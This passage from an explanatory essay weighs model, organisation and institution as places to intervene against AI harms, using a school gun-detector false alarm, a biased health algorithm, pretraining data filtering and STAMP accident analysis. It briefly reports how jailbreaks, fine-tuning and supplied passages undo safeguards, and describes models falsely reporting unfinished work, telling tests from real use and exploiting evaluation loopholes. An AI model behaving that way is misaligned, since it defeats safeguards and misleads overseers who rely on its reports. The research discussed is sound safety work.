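# Choosing where to intervene against AI harms: models, organisations or institutions

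## Models, organisations and institutions as places to intervene

People who want to reduce harm from artificial intelligence (AI) can change a trained model, the organisation that builds or uses it, or the laws and public bodies that oversee such organisations. There is disagreement in AI safety and AI policy about which of these deserves priority. A false alarm at an American school in 2025 is a useful first example because its timeline is public and there is some case for each kind of change.

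On 20 October 2025, a gun-detection system at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old who had been eating Doritos with friends after football practice. The software, made by the security company Omnilert, runs on footage from the district's existing cameras. According to the timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and by 7:06 two district safety officials and a police representative had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17 the principal, who had not noticed the cancellation, reported the alert to the school resource officer (a police officer who works with the school), who called the local precinct. The first patrol officer arrived at 7:23. According to the students' later complaint, as retold by Simpson (2026) in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's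 Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, eight officers came, several with guns drawn, and handcuffed and searched Allen and three friends. They found no weapon.

Omnilert could improve its classifier, the part of the software that sorts images into "gun" and "not a gun", by training it on more footage of hands holding snack packets and phones. The district could require a trained person to confirm a weapon before anyone calls the police. Maryland could decide which detectors schools may use and what evidence about their errors to require. The district already had a human check, which worked within two minutes, but nothing prevented the principal from calling the police without confirmation.

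### What the three levels are

A *model* is the trained neural network, apart from the software, people and rules around it. At Kenwood, the model is the network that processes camera frames and outputs a score. The students allege that it put the probability of a firearm at 90 percent (Matthews 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*). An *AI system* is a model together with the software, tools, filters and interface through which people use it. At Kenwood, the system also includes the camera feed, the threshold above which a score triggers an alert, and the text message with its enlargeable picture.

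The *developer* is the organisation that trains a model, here Omnilert. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses an AI system, here the school district. The county police don't fit either definition exactly, because they did not train the detector and the district holds the contract for it. But ten of the fifteen people who received the Kenwood alert worked for the police, so it is reasonable to treat the police as a second deployer. The local news outlet The Banner reported those figures from the findings of Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education.

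An *institution* is a lasting set of rules and bodies outside the company, such as a regulator, a court or a duty to report accidents. A school that runs a detector counts as an organisation here, although everyday English would also call it an institution. The inspector general, who investigated the incident after complaints and required a written reply from the district, is part of an institution.

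The *level of intervention* is what the intervention changes. At the model level, engineers change the network's weights, the numbers set during training. At the organisation level, a developer or deployer changes its staffing, its procedures, the software it wraps around a model, or its decisions about what to release or buy. At the institution level, legislators, courts or public bodies change the rules and oversight that apply to many organisations at once.

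One intervention often sets off another. A new statute might require a company to hold back a product until its engineers have retrained the model. The legislators would then have changed an institution, the managers a release decision, and the engineers the model's weights. It helps to name each change separately, because any of them can fail while the others go ahead. After Kenwood, the inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, have staff open them in Omnilert's app, and hold training twice a year. These recommendations came from an institution and were aimed at an organisation, and none of them would change the classifier.

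### Borderline cases

An output filter is a program that checks what a model produces and blocks some of it. It belongs at the organisation level, though people often group it with training as a "technical" fix. The filter leaves the network unchanged, and the organisation that runs the AI system installs it, decides how strict to make it and can switch it off at any time. Omnilert's alert threshold also belongs at this level, because it can be changed without retraining. Raising it would cut false alarms, but the system would miss more guns.

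A usage policy, which sets out what customers may not do with a developer's model, is also an organisation-level intervention. Training the model to refuse the forbidden requests is a model-level intervention with the same purpose. Hiring a safety team is an organisation-level intervention, whatever the team works on. It changes the model's weights only when someone uses the team's work in training.

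Industry standards are harder to classify. They count as institutions because no single company owns them, they outlast the people who wrote them, and buyers or courts can hold a company to them, but they are weak institutions while nobody checks compliance. The classification of an outside audit depends on who can order it and who sees the results. An audit is organisational if the developer commissions it, limits it as it likes and need not share or act on the findings. The same tests by the same auditor would be institutional if a statute required them and the findings went to a regulator.

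Much of the safety work on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time, is organisational in that sense. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated frameworks describing how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. According to the report, most risk management is voluntary, but a few jurisdictions are starting to make some practices legal requirements. When a legislature makes a framework legally binding, the company can no longer drop it at will, even if its text stays the same.

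### Four separate questions

Two people can agree on every fact about an incident and still disagree about the right level, because they are answering different questions. Four are worth keeping apart:

- Where did the harm arise?
- Where would a fix work best?
- On whom does the law place duties?
- Who should pay?

At Kenwood the harm arose in several places. The classifier produced a false alert, and Omnilert's own reviewers passed it on. A company spokesperson, Blake Mitchell, told The Banner that the image still looks like a gun to most people even when they know it is not one; Allen, who saw the picture when police showed it to him, said it looked like a bag of chips. The state investigators put the trigger down to the position and angle of his hand. They also found that a user who enlarges the picture on a phone can miss the message that cancels the alert. Then the principal, the resource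 officer and the patrol officers each acted on information that was already out of date. Take away any one of these steps and the boys probably finish their snack in peace. (There are harder cases: Paz (2025), in *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance*, argues that harm can arise with no single component defective.)

The dispute about race at Kenwood involves the same question. The inspector general found no bias in the software because it tracks moving objects and takes no account of a person's race or gender. But a detector with no racial input can still make more mistakes about some groups than others, and only measured error rates would show whether this one does. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, also questioned whether the principal would have alerted anyone had the boys been white. No test of the classifier can answer that, because it is a question about the people who receive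 the alerts.

The best place to fix a problem may not be where it began. Matthews reports from the inspector general's investigation that Omnilert's monitoring discarded 96 percent of the objects the software flagged, and that fewer than 1 percent of the alerts it forwarded to the district between November 2023 and November 2025 warranted a call to the police. At those rates, out of 10,000 flagged objects, about 400 would reach the district and fewer than four would warrant a call. Matthews disputes the students' claim that over 99 percent of alerts were false, because some involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a second look. Still, the figures show how much screening people have to do. If the classifier raised half as many false alarms, people would still have to dismiss nearly everything they saw, and the route by which the principal reached the police would remain open.

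Tuning the detector to raise fewer alerts also makes it more likely to miss a real gun. An Omnilert system was running at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025 but issued no alert before a student shot and killed a 16-year-old girl. A survivor has sued both Omnilert and the firm that installed the system. Omnilert says the system issued no alert because the gunman was not close enough to the cameras, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Legal Brief*. If so, placing the cameras better might have helped more than training the network better.

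Changing the deployer's procedure seems to have fewer drawbacks. Charles County, also in Maryland, uses the same product but sends alerts only to its security team. Its director of school safety, Jason Stoddard, told The Banner that the district has had no false positives. This is one official's account of a smaller district, and he evidently does not count the toy weapons that his team follows up. Limiting who receives alerts also has a drawback, because in a real attack the principal may be the nearest adult able to act and would hear later. Even so, the Kenwood sequence was easiest to interrupt at the level of the deployer's procedure. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1331 child-related incidents, codes the detector's unreliability as the primary failure but looks for the remedy in the escalation procedure. However, its note that the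 case had no human confirmation step is hard to reconcile with the district's timeline.

Legal duties differ in whom they bind. Constitutional limits on searches bind police officers and other public officials, but generally not software vendors. The proposed federal AI Civil Rights Act would require covered private companies to assess the civil rights risks of their systems, and would leave public schools and police to other rules. Maryland has legislated for school systems. As introduced, the bill required each local system to adopt an AI policy, name an AI coordinator and buy AI tools in line with state requirements, according to Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2026). AfroTech reports that the act took effect on 1 June 2026. Such procurement rules could cover gun detectors if the state's requirements extend to security software. The Maryland General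 Assembly (2025) had earlier ordered a study of weapons detection in schools, including AI software. The study, which Maryland Center for School Safety's *MCSS Interim Report 2025* (2025) describes as a two-year project, does not require districts to change anything.

The four students sued on 17 November 2026. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents them, lists the defendants as Omnilert, the county, its board of education, and individual school and police officials. The students allege unlawful searches by the police, inadequate procedures by school officials, and negligence by Omnilert. They want damages and a court order that would stop the county and its schools from using this detector or a comparable one until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. The developer may therefore have to pay, while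 the order would bind the deployers. One can think that Omnilert should bear part of the cost of an alert its own reviewers let through and still think that the surest way to prevent a repeat is to change what happens to a cancelled alert.

### Where thinking in levels comes from

Safety researchers worked with levels long before they applied them to AI systems. The usual reference is Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer with a background in nuclear safety. His *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997) presents the control of dangerous work as a hierarchy. Government, at the top, passes laws. Regulators and industry associations turn the laws into rules, companies turn the rules into policies, and managers turn the policies into plans. Staff, at the bottom, carry out the plans, and the physical danger is in their work. Decisions travel down the hierarchy and information about actual conditions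 travels up, and control weakens when either flow breaks.

Rasmussen objected that scholars each studied one layer of this hierarchy and hardly anyone studied the connections between layers. Lawyers studied the top, while psychologists and engineers studied the bottom. One of his examples was the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. The people who dealt with ship design, harbour layout, cargo, passengers and timetables had each made choices that looked sensible within their own area, but none of them could see how the choices would combine. He also thought that cost pressure and the wish to save effort gradually push everyday practice towards the edge of what is safe. On that view, correcting the last person's mistake achieves little, because the same pressures will lead to failure in some other way.

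Model, organisation and institution condense this hierarchy into three levels. Government and regulators are institutions; company, managers and staff make up the organisation; and the model is part of the work at the bottom. The fit is imperfect, since Rasmussen mostly had in mind a company in charge of its own hazardous process, whereas a developer may supply one model to hundreds of deployers, each of which sees only its own use of it. Even so, both of his flows failed at Kenwood. The principal missed the cancellation that was sent out, and the inspector general's staff could not confirm that administrators had received in-person training before the detector went live, because they got no attendance logs.

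*Sociotechnical analysis* applies this way of thinking to AI. It treats technology, people, organisations and rules as one system, and looks for the source of a harm in how they work together. Laura Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, published an influential early version for generative AI (models that produce text, images and other media) in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023). They divided safety testing into three layers. Tests of capability examine what an AI system produces when nobody is relying on it. Tests of human interaction examine what happens when people use it, for instance whether they believe a false statement in its output. Tests of systemic impact examine the effects of widespread use on society, the economy and the environment, such as a general loss of trust in public information. They found that most of the tests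 that existed in 2023 measured capability.

For a gun detector, a capability test would count false alarms on recorded footage. In a test of human interaction, researchers might hand principals a phone showing an alert that colleagues have already cancelled, and record how many call the police. Research on systemic impact would track how years of alerts affect relations between pupils and officers. These layers, where researchers look for harm, do not correspond one to one with the levels at which someone can intervene. If many principals called the police in the phone test, the district could shorten its list of recipients, Omnilert could redesign the message so that a cancelled alert no longer opens, or the state could forbid officers to respond to alerts that a trained reviewer has not confirmed.

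## What changing a model can achieve

At Kenwood, a better classifier would not have prevented the principal from acting on a cancelled alert. Other harms come more directly from what a model learned in training. Engineers have largely removed some of these by training the model differently, without anyone at the deployer having to behave better.

### Four ways to change a model

Developers usually build a language model in two stages. During *pretraining*, the network gains nearly all its knowledge by learning to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. During *post-training*, the developer uses far fewer examples to shape how the model answers. *Fine-tuning* means any further training of an existing model, whoever does it.

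To filter training data, engineers build a classifier that marks documents on a dangerous subject, delete those documents, and pretrain a model on the rest. The model then has little chance to learn the subject in training, though it may infer some of it from related material, and it can still use whatever a user pastes into the conversation. Filtering can't fix an existing model, so the developer has to pretrain a new one.

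Fine-tuning on preferred answers changes behaviour more than knowledge. In the simplest version, experts write good answers to sample prompts and engineers train the model to imitate them. In another, people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Engineers then train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score r, usually so that the probability of people preferring answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If A scores one point higher than B, people should therefore prefer it about 73 percent of the time. The engineers then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. This can change tone, caution and habits across thousands of subjects, but the model learns to give the answers raters prefer, which sometimes include confident mistakes.

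Refusal training uses the same technique, with a polite refusal as the preferred answer to a dangerous request. It is inexpensive, but the knowledge stays in the network. Rathi and Radford (2026) point out in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that people can get at this knowledge with jailbreaks (prompts worded to get round a refusal) or a little fine-tuning. *Unlearning*, which is further training meant to erase knowledge after pretraining, has so far had the same weakness.

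Changing the objective means changing what counts as success during training. A predictive model learns from past cases, each with a *label*, the outcome the model should predict. Changing the label produces a different model from the same data and training procedure. This can fix errors that come from predicting the wrong outcome, provided someone has recorded the right one.

A school or hospital that buys a finished product can make hardly any of these changes. In practice, only the developer does safety training and data curation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, notes that both need large datasets, a lot of computing power and access to the training process.

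### A new prediction target for a US health-risk algorithm

The best-known repair of this kind began with a 2019 study of American health care. Many health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra nursing and appointments. Places are scarce, so many systems use a commercial algorithm that scores patients on the previous year's insurance claims. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained the scores, the inputs and the later medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically put forward for the programme, and doctors were asked to consider it for those above the 55th.

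The algorithm had no information about race, yet Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. The disparity came from the developer's choice of next year's medical costs as the label to predict, on the reasonable assumption that sicker people cost more.

The algorithm's cost forecasts were fair to both Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system and differences in how doctors treat Black patients. Whatever the reasons, a Black patient had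 lower expected costs than an equally ill white patient, so the algorithm gave the Black patient a lower score.

Let R be the score and Y some outcome. The score is unbiased for Y if Black and white patients with the same score have the same average outcome, that is, if E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white]. The score was roughly unbiased for cost but not for illness. A more accurate cost forecast would not have helped, because an accurate forecast reproduces the gap in spending.

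To test the explanation, the researchers trained three new algorithms on the same patients, changing only the label, and looked at who scored above the 97th percentile.

| Label used in training | Black patients in the top group | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
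| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The health label nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients in the selected group. That group also accounted for less of the total cost, which matters to an insurer that runs the programme to save money.

The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on its own data on 3,695,943 patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. When the manufacturer changed only the label, to one that combined predicted health and predicted cost, the excess fell 84 percent, to 7,758. This result concerns scores and doesn't show that more sick patients received care. The new version was still a prototype when the study came out.

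The doctors corrected very little. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2 percent were Black. Picking patients at random within each band of scores would have given 18.3 percent, and picking those with the worst predicted health within each band would have given 26.9 percent. Trained reviewers at Kenwood caught the false alert within two minutes, but a doctor looking at one patient at a time had no easy way to notice that the whole scoring scale was skewed. I think this is one of the strongest arguments for changing the model.

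The weak point is the choice of what the model should predict, which people make before training starts. Cost was the industry's standard choice. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, it too judged them by how well they predicted cost. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) adds that the developers in this case were explicitly worried about bias and still failed to see that using cost as a stand-in for illness concealed it. The repair came after outsiders had gained unusual access to the data, and the manufacturer cooperated voluntarily.

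### Are algorithms easier to fix than people?

*Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (Mullainathan, 2019) compares the health study with an earlier experiment on hiring. Sendhil Mullainathan, an economist who co-wrote both studies, had worked with Marianne Bertrand to answer real job advertisements with fictitious résumés. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50 percent more callbacks. The experiment took months of faxing and waiting, and the average result did not show which firms had discriminated. Nor did it suggest a remedy, since training against implicit bias has at best a modest effect. With the health algorithm, researchers could in effect run hundreds of thousands of checks on what it would do with a given patient, and they soon had a working prototype of a fairer one.

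Kleinberg, Ludwig and Mullainathan, writing with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, make the related argument that building an algorithm requires its makers to specify what they want, which exposes trade-offs that a human decision-maker can leave vague. Axios' *A tug-of-war over biased AI* (2019) called people who think this way "bias-fixers" and their opponents "bias-blockers". The blockers hold that AI has no place in some high-stakes decisions, an objection that choosing a better training label does not address.

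Mullainathan is persuasive about repairing algorithms but less so about discovering their flaws. According to the health study, most large-scale algorithms are proprietary, so independent researchers have to work from the outside and can seldom tell why a disparity arises. Mullainathan concedes much of this, and his case for fixing models also depends on an institution. He writes that the benefits require "proper regulation", including stored training data and a well-funded agency with trained auditors, and that the United States had no such regulation.

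Auditors also need a reliable way to measure fairness. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) criticises the common practice of computing one fairness score and comparing it with a fixed threshold. Chance alone can push the score above the threshold when groups are small, and a real disparity can stay below it when they are large. A model can also favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, so that the two biases cancel out in the overall score.

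### Filtering dangerous knowledge out of open-weight models

The case for working on the model is strongest where no organisation controls its use. The developer of an *open-weight* model publishes its trained weights, which anyone can download, copy and alter, and cannot recall the copies. *Deep Ignorance*, a summary by EleutherAI, the non-profit research group behind much of this work, observes that refusals and input filters are plausible safeguards only when users go through an interface that the developer monitors. On a private computer, a user can delete the filter and train away the refusals.

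*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether missing knowledge would last longer. The researchers pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on unfiltered text and the others on text filtered using a list of terms from 24,453 papers related to biological threats. The strong filter dropped every document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8 percent of the pretraining documents. A gentler version sent some of the flagged documents to a classifier and kept the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training.

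The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on questions about biological threats and about as well on everything else the researchers tested. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the missing material, as an attacker might. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the best post-training safeguards withstood. Even training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid *circuit breaking*, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, but it gave the filtered models no new knowledge of threats. A company that adapts a model for its own paperwork could therefore remove some safeguards without meaning to.

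In later experiments, Rathi and Radford removed single tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. This left their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, as weak at medicine as a model trained on unfiltered text with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents was equivalent to cutting computing power by a factor of about 30. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further and trained against medical text at intervals during pretraining. An attacker then needed over 20 times as many tokens to restore the knowledge as after filtering alone.

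These multiples are impressive, but they apply to a low starting cost. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one attack on the models from *Deep Ignorance* costs about $50 in computing time. Twenty times that is still only $1,000, if the multiple carries over. Their own experiments used models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made these models worse at predicting the effects of viral mutations, especially the largest ones. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored the ability for about $80 at most.

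An attacker may lack the data. O'Brien and colleagues note that the collection of threat-related papers and test questions they used cost over $200,000, and a truly dangerous one might be harder to assemble. But viral protein sequences are already in research databases. Filtering therefore seems to protect best when the missing knowledge is scarce, and to do little more than delay an attacker who can download it.

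Filtering also fails when someone gives the model the missing knowledge. In an "open-book" test, O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer before the question, as a search tool might, and the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but combining the passage with fine-tuning defeated every defence they tried. Results like these are one reason some researchers doubt that safety is a property of a model at all.

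Commercial developers also filter pretraining data, but they disclose little about it, so buyers have to take their word for how much they removed. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33 percent relative to the random-guessing baseline, and useful abilities remained intact. OpenAI has said that it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the data for its 2025 open-weight model. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, complained to Fortune (2025) that the companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining.

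### Training better answers for people in distress

Deleting documents from a model's training data won't teach it how to answer someone who is suicidal. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this filtering can keep a model from learning precise facts, which come from a small number of documents, but can't prevent propensities such as toxicity or a readiness to go along with harmful requests. Developers rely on fine-tuning for those.

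OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). It had written detailed guides to good and bad answers in sensitive conversations, asked outside experts to review them, and trained the model to follow them. More than 170 clinicians took part, some by writing ideal answers and others by rating the model's. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports three kinds of result.

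| Type of conversation | Estimated fall in undesired answers in real use | Fall in undesired answers as rated by clinicians | Answers that passed OpenAI's automated test, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 65% | 39% | 27% → 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | about 80% | 42% | 50% → 97% |

The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, an older model, but the other columns use the August version of GPT-5 as the baseline, so the columns don't measure the same improvement. The automated test used conversations chosen to be difficult, so its failure rates don't show how often the model fails in everyday use.

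One update to a model reaches everyone who uses it, and a bad update would reach them as fast as a good one. OpenAI estimates that 0.15 percent of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That is 150,000 people a week for every 100 million users, far more than any team of human reviewers could follow in real time.

OpenAI defined the desired behaviour, ran the tests and published the results. The clinicians are a partial check, but they agreed with each other only 71 to 77 percent of the time on whether an answer was acceptable. None of the figures measure what happened to users afterwards. Besides changing the model, OpenAI widened access to crisis hotlines, sent some sensitive conversations to safer models and added reminders to take breaks. It credits the fall in bad answers about self-harm to "additional safeguards" as well as the new model.

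The two levels are even harder to separate in the company's next round of work. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training the model to notice danger that builds up slowly. It also describes "safety summaries", short notes on worrying earlier conversations that a separate model writes and the system supplies when they seem relevant. In long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50 percent in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16 percent where the danger was to others. Across several conversations, the gains for GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, were 39 and 52 percent respectively. These figures come from internal tests on hard cases, and OpenAI gives no starting rates, so a 50 percent improvement could mean a rise from 60 to 90 percent or from 20 to 30 percent.

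### Tests before release and faults that users cannot see

A developer can test a model in thousands of dangerous conversations before releasing it. It can also attack the model's safeguards, as O'Brien and colleagues did, and withhold the model if they fail. A new procedure for school staff is much harder to test beforehand, since its weaknesses may appear only under the pressure of a real alarm.

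But the tests have to measure the right thing. The standard multiple-choice test of threat-related biology offers four answers to each question, so guessing should score 25 percent. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent. They removed the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. A less careful developer could have mistaken this kind of shortcut for knowledge of biology, or concluded that a model had become safer when it had only lost the shortcut.

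Deception is the hardest fault to test for and the one for which users most depend on the developer. Suppose raters reward reports that look complete, and a model learns to describe work it has not done. A deployer's staff might catch a few false reports by checking samples, but they can't change what training rewarded. Only someone who can retrain the model can remove the behaviour, and they have to detect it first. Bengio and colleagues warn that detection is getting harder, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A good test result before release may therefore be weak evidence of how the model will behave afterwards.

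Developers can partly make up for this by studying real conversations, as OpenAI did for its estimates of undesired answers. They usually can't do this with open-weight models, because the conversations take place on other people's machines. Developers are therefore least able to check how models behave after release when those models most need safeguards built into their weights.

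## Is safety a property of the model?

The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could answer questions about biological threats when given the missing facts, without any change to their weights. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard such dependence on context as normal. They argued in *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay for their newsletter AI Snake Oil, that with few exceptions nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying how and where people will use it.

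### The argument from missing context

Narayanan and Kapoor reason in three steps:

- Whether an output does harm usually depends on who uses it and what for.
- The model often lacks that information, and anyone who wants to misuse the model can hold the information back.
- Developers therefore can't secure safety by changing the model alone, and most defences against misuse have to be somewhere else.

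Their main example is phishing, in which an email tricks the reader into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email itself is ordinary and might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to click. The harm is in the web page behind the link, which the model never processed. To make a model refuse all phishing emails, a developer would have to train it to refuse to write emails, including honest marketing. The attacker doesn't need a jailbreak, because a persuasive email breaks no rule. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather improve email scanners and lists of dangerous addresses, which work equally well whether a person or a model wrote the message.

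Disinformation raises the same difficulty. Research has found that true but misleading posts on social media did 50 times as much as false ones to increase vaccine hesitancy. A model that never produced a false sentence could still summarise real news stories for someone who adds the misleading framing later.

The argument works well for these examples, though the claim that models lack context is weaker than it was in 2024. Many models now work as agents that can open links and read files. Companies can also build systems that supply more context, as OpenAI did with its notes on worrying earlier conversations. The extra context helps when users aren't hiding their purpose, but a phisher can ask for the email first and add the link afterwards.

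A company that hosts a model can also look back over the hundreds of requests one account has made, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider far easier than judging each request as it arrives. This requires a change to the organisation's monitoring but not to the model.

### Requests where context matters little

When someone asks a model for detailed instructions for a weapon that could kill thousands of people, the model still can't tell who that person is, but the developer can choose a sensible default without knowing.

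Suppose a share p of the people who make some request intend harm. If helping one of them causes harm H and helping an honest user brings benefit B, refusing everyone is the better policy when pH > (1 − p)B. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose one requester in 10,000 intends harm and B is 1. If H is 100 for a phishing email, the left side is 0.01 and the right side is almost 1, so the model should write the email. If H is 10 million for weapon instructions, the left side is 1,000, so the model should refuse. Context improves the estimate of p, but when H is large enough, this rarely changes the decision.

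Narayanan and Kapoor accept this reasoning in one case. They first listed sexual images made without consent as an exception to their rule, then withdrew the example when a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the person in the picture consented. They still think that refusing to generate any nude images is a worthwhile trade-off, unlike refusing to write any emails. They kept two exceptions, child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it, and memorised copyrighted text.

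Narayanan and Kapoor resist extending the list to biological weapons. They argue that the information is already on the internet, and that the hard steps are getting materials, growing cultures safely and spreading the result. They also argue that most questions along the way would be about ordinary synthetic biology, so a model that could never help a bioterrorist would have to refuse all bioengineering questions. This second argument is stronger, because an attacker can ask those questions one at a time, but it shows only that refusal can't give complete protection. A developer can still train a model to refuse the most specific and dangerous requests without hindering biologists much. The value of doing so depends on how much the answers add to what a search engine finds, and Narayanan and Kapoor recommend measuring that added risk.

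Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety interventions make sense at the model level and others at the level of the system or its deployment. O'Keefe thinks that finding the best place to intervene takes skill and that blanket statements ruling out either level are unhelpful.

The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. O'Keefe is writing about where to intervene, while Narayanan and Kapoor's title is about where safety can be assessed. They write that aligning models is not useless, and that their argument applies less strongly to bias and accidents than to misuse, so the repaired health-risk algorithm is not a counterexample to their argument. The remaining disagreement is about defences against misuse, which Narayanan and Kapoor would put outside the model unless there is a special reason not to. O'Keefe would decide case by case.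 O'Keefe's position is easier to defend, but it gives a developer with a limited budget less guidance.

### Accidents in which every part works

Even without misuse, a system's safety can depend on where people use it, so safety engineers traditionally assess it in that setting. For a self-driving car, this means particular roads, speed limits and weather. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call this "downstream" safety. They call most safety work on frontier AI "upstream" because that work deals with dangers that aren't specific to one application, such as a model's ability to evade human control or explain how to make bombs.

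Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the case for intervening downstream in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), which describes an accident at a chemical plant in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and of cooling water to a condenser. The programmers had been told that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the computer should sound an alarm and leave all its controls as they were. One day, the computer had just added catalyst and begun to increase the cooling water when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It sounded the alarm and froze the controls, which left the cooling water at a low rate. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air.

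The software and every other component did what their specifications required, so a more reliable computer would also have frozen the controls. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) gives the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as another example. The spacecraft's legs produced spurious signals as they unfolded, which was normal. The software's engineers had been told that such signals would indicate a landing, so the software treated them as one and shut down the engines too early.

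Leveson uses these cases to separate two ideas that engineers often confuse. *Reliability* is the probability that something meets its specification over time and under given conditions. *Safety* is the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses. A system can have either without the other. Plant operators who ignore the written procedure are unreliable, but ignoring it sometimes prevents an accident. The two can also conflict. A stronger pressure tank, for example, bursts less often but does more damage when it does.

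Safety is what Leveson calls an *emergent property*, a property of a whole system that can't be determined by examining its parts separately. An engineer can test a valve's reliability on a workbench, but has to know what the valve is connected to in order to judge whether it is safe.

### How STAMP analyses an accident

Many accident investigations reconstruct a chain of events and look for the step that failed. Leveson objects that the chain's starting point is arbitrary, and that investigators looking for someone to blame tend to stop when they find a suitable person. Her alternative is STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), where "model" means a way of explaining accidents. STAMP treats an accident as a failure of control and looks for the reasons at every layer, from the machine up to the legislature.

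The analysis starts with *constraints*, the conditions that must hold for the system to be safe. For a school gun detector, one constraint might be that police never confront a pupil over an alert that reviewers have cancelled. The analyst then draws the layers of control. At each layer a controller, which may be a person, an organisation or software, instructs the layer below and receives feedback from it. The controller acts on a picture of what is happening below, which Leveson calls a process model. If that picture is wrong, even a competent controller can make a dangerous decision.

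Applied to Kenwood, the method would lead to questions like these:

| Layer | What it should have enforced | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Detector and its reviewers | Pass on only plausible threats | Why did the reviewers accept the image? |
| Principal | Call for police only over a live alert | Why did the principal still believe the alert was live? |
| School district | Make sure that staff see and act on cancellations | Why could one person bypass the safety team's decision? |
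| State | Set minimum procedures for schools that use detectors | Did anyone have the duty to check the procedures before an incident? |

The principal's process model was 11 minutes out of date. An event-chain analysis might stop at the principal's mistake. STAMP requires the analyst to ask why the feedback didn't arrive, which leads to the phone display, the training records and the list of recipients.

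This looks much like Rasmussen's hierarchy, and Leveson says STAMP builds on its upper levels. The main difference is that Leveson applies the same analysis to the technical system and its design process, whereas Rasmussen concentrated on operations. STAMP can therefore cover a developer's choice of training data as well as a school's use of the finished product. Its weakness as a guide to action is that it produces a long list of things to repair without ranking them. Leveson reports that methods based on it have proved cheaper and more effective than older ones, but that is the inventor's own assessment.

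### Insufficient or misplaced?

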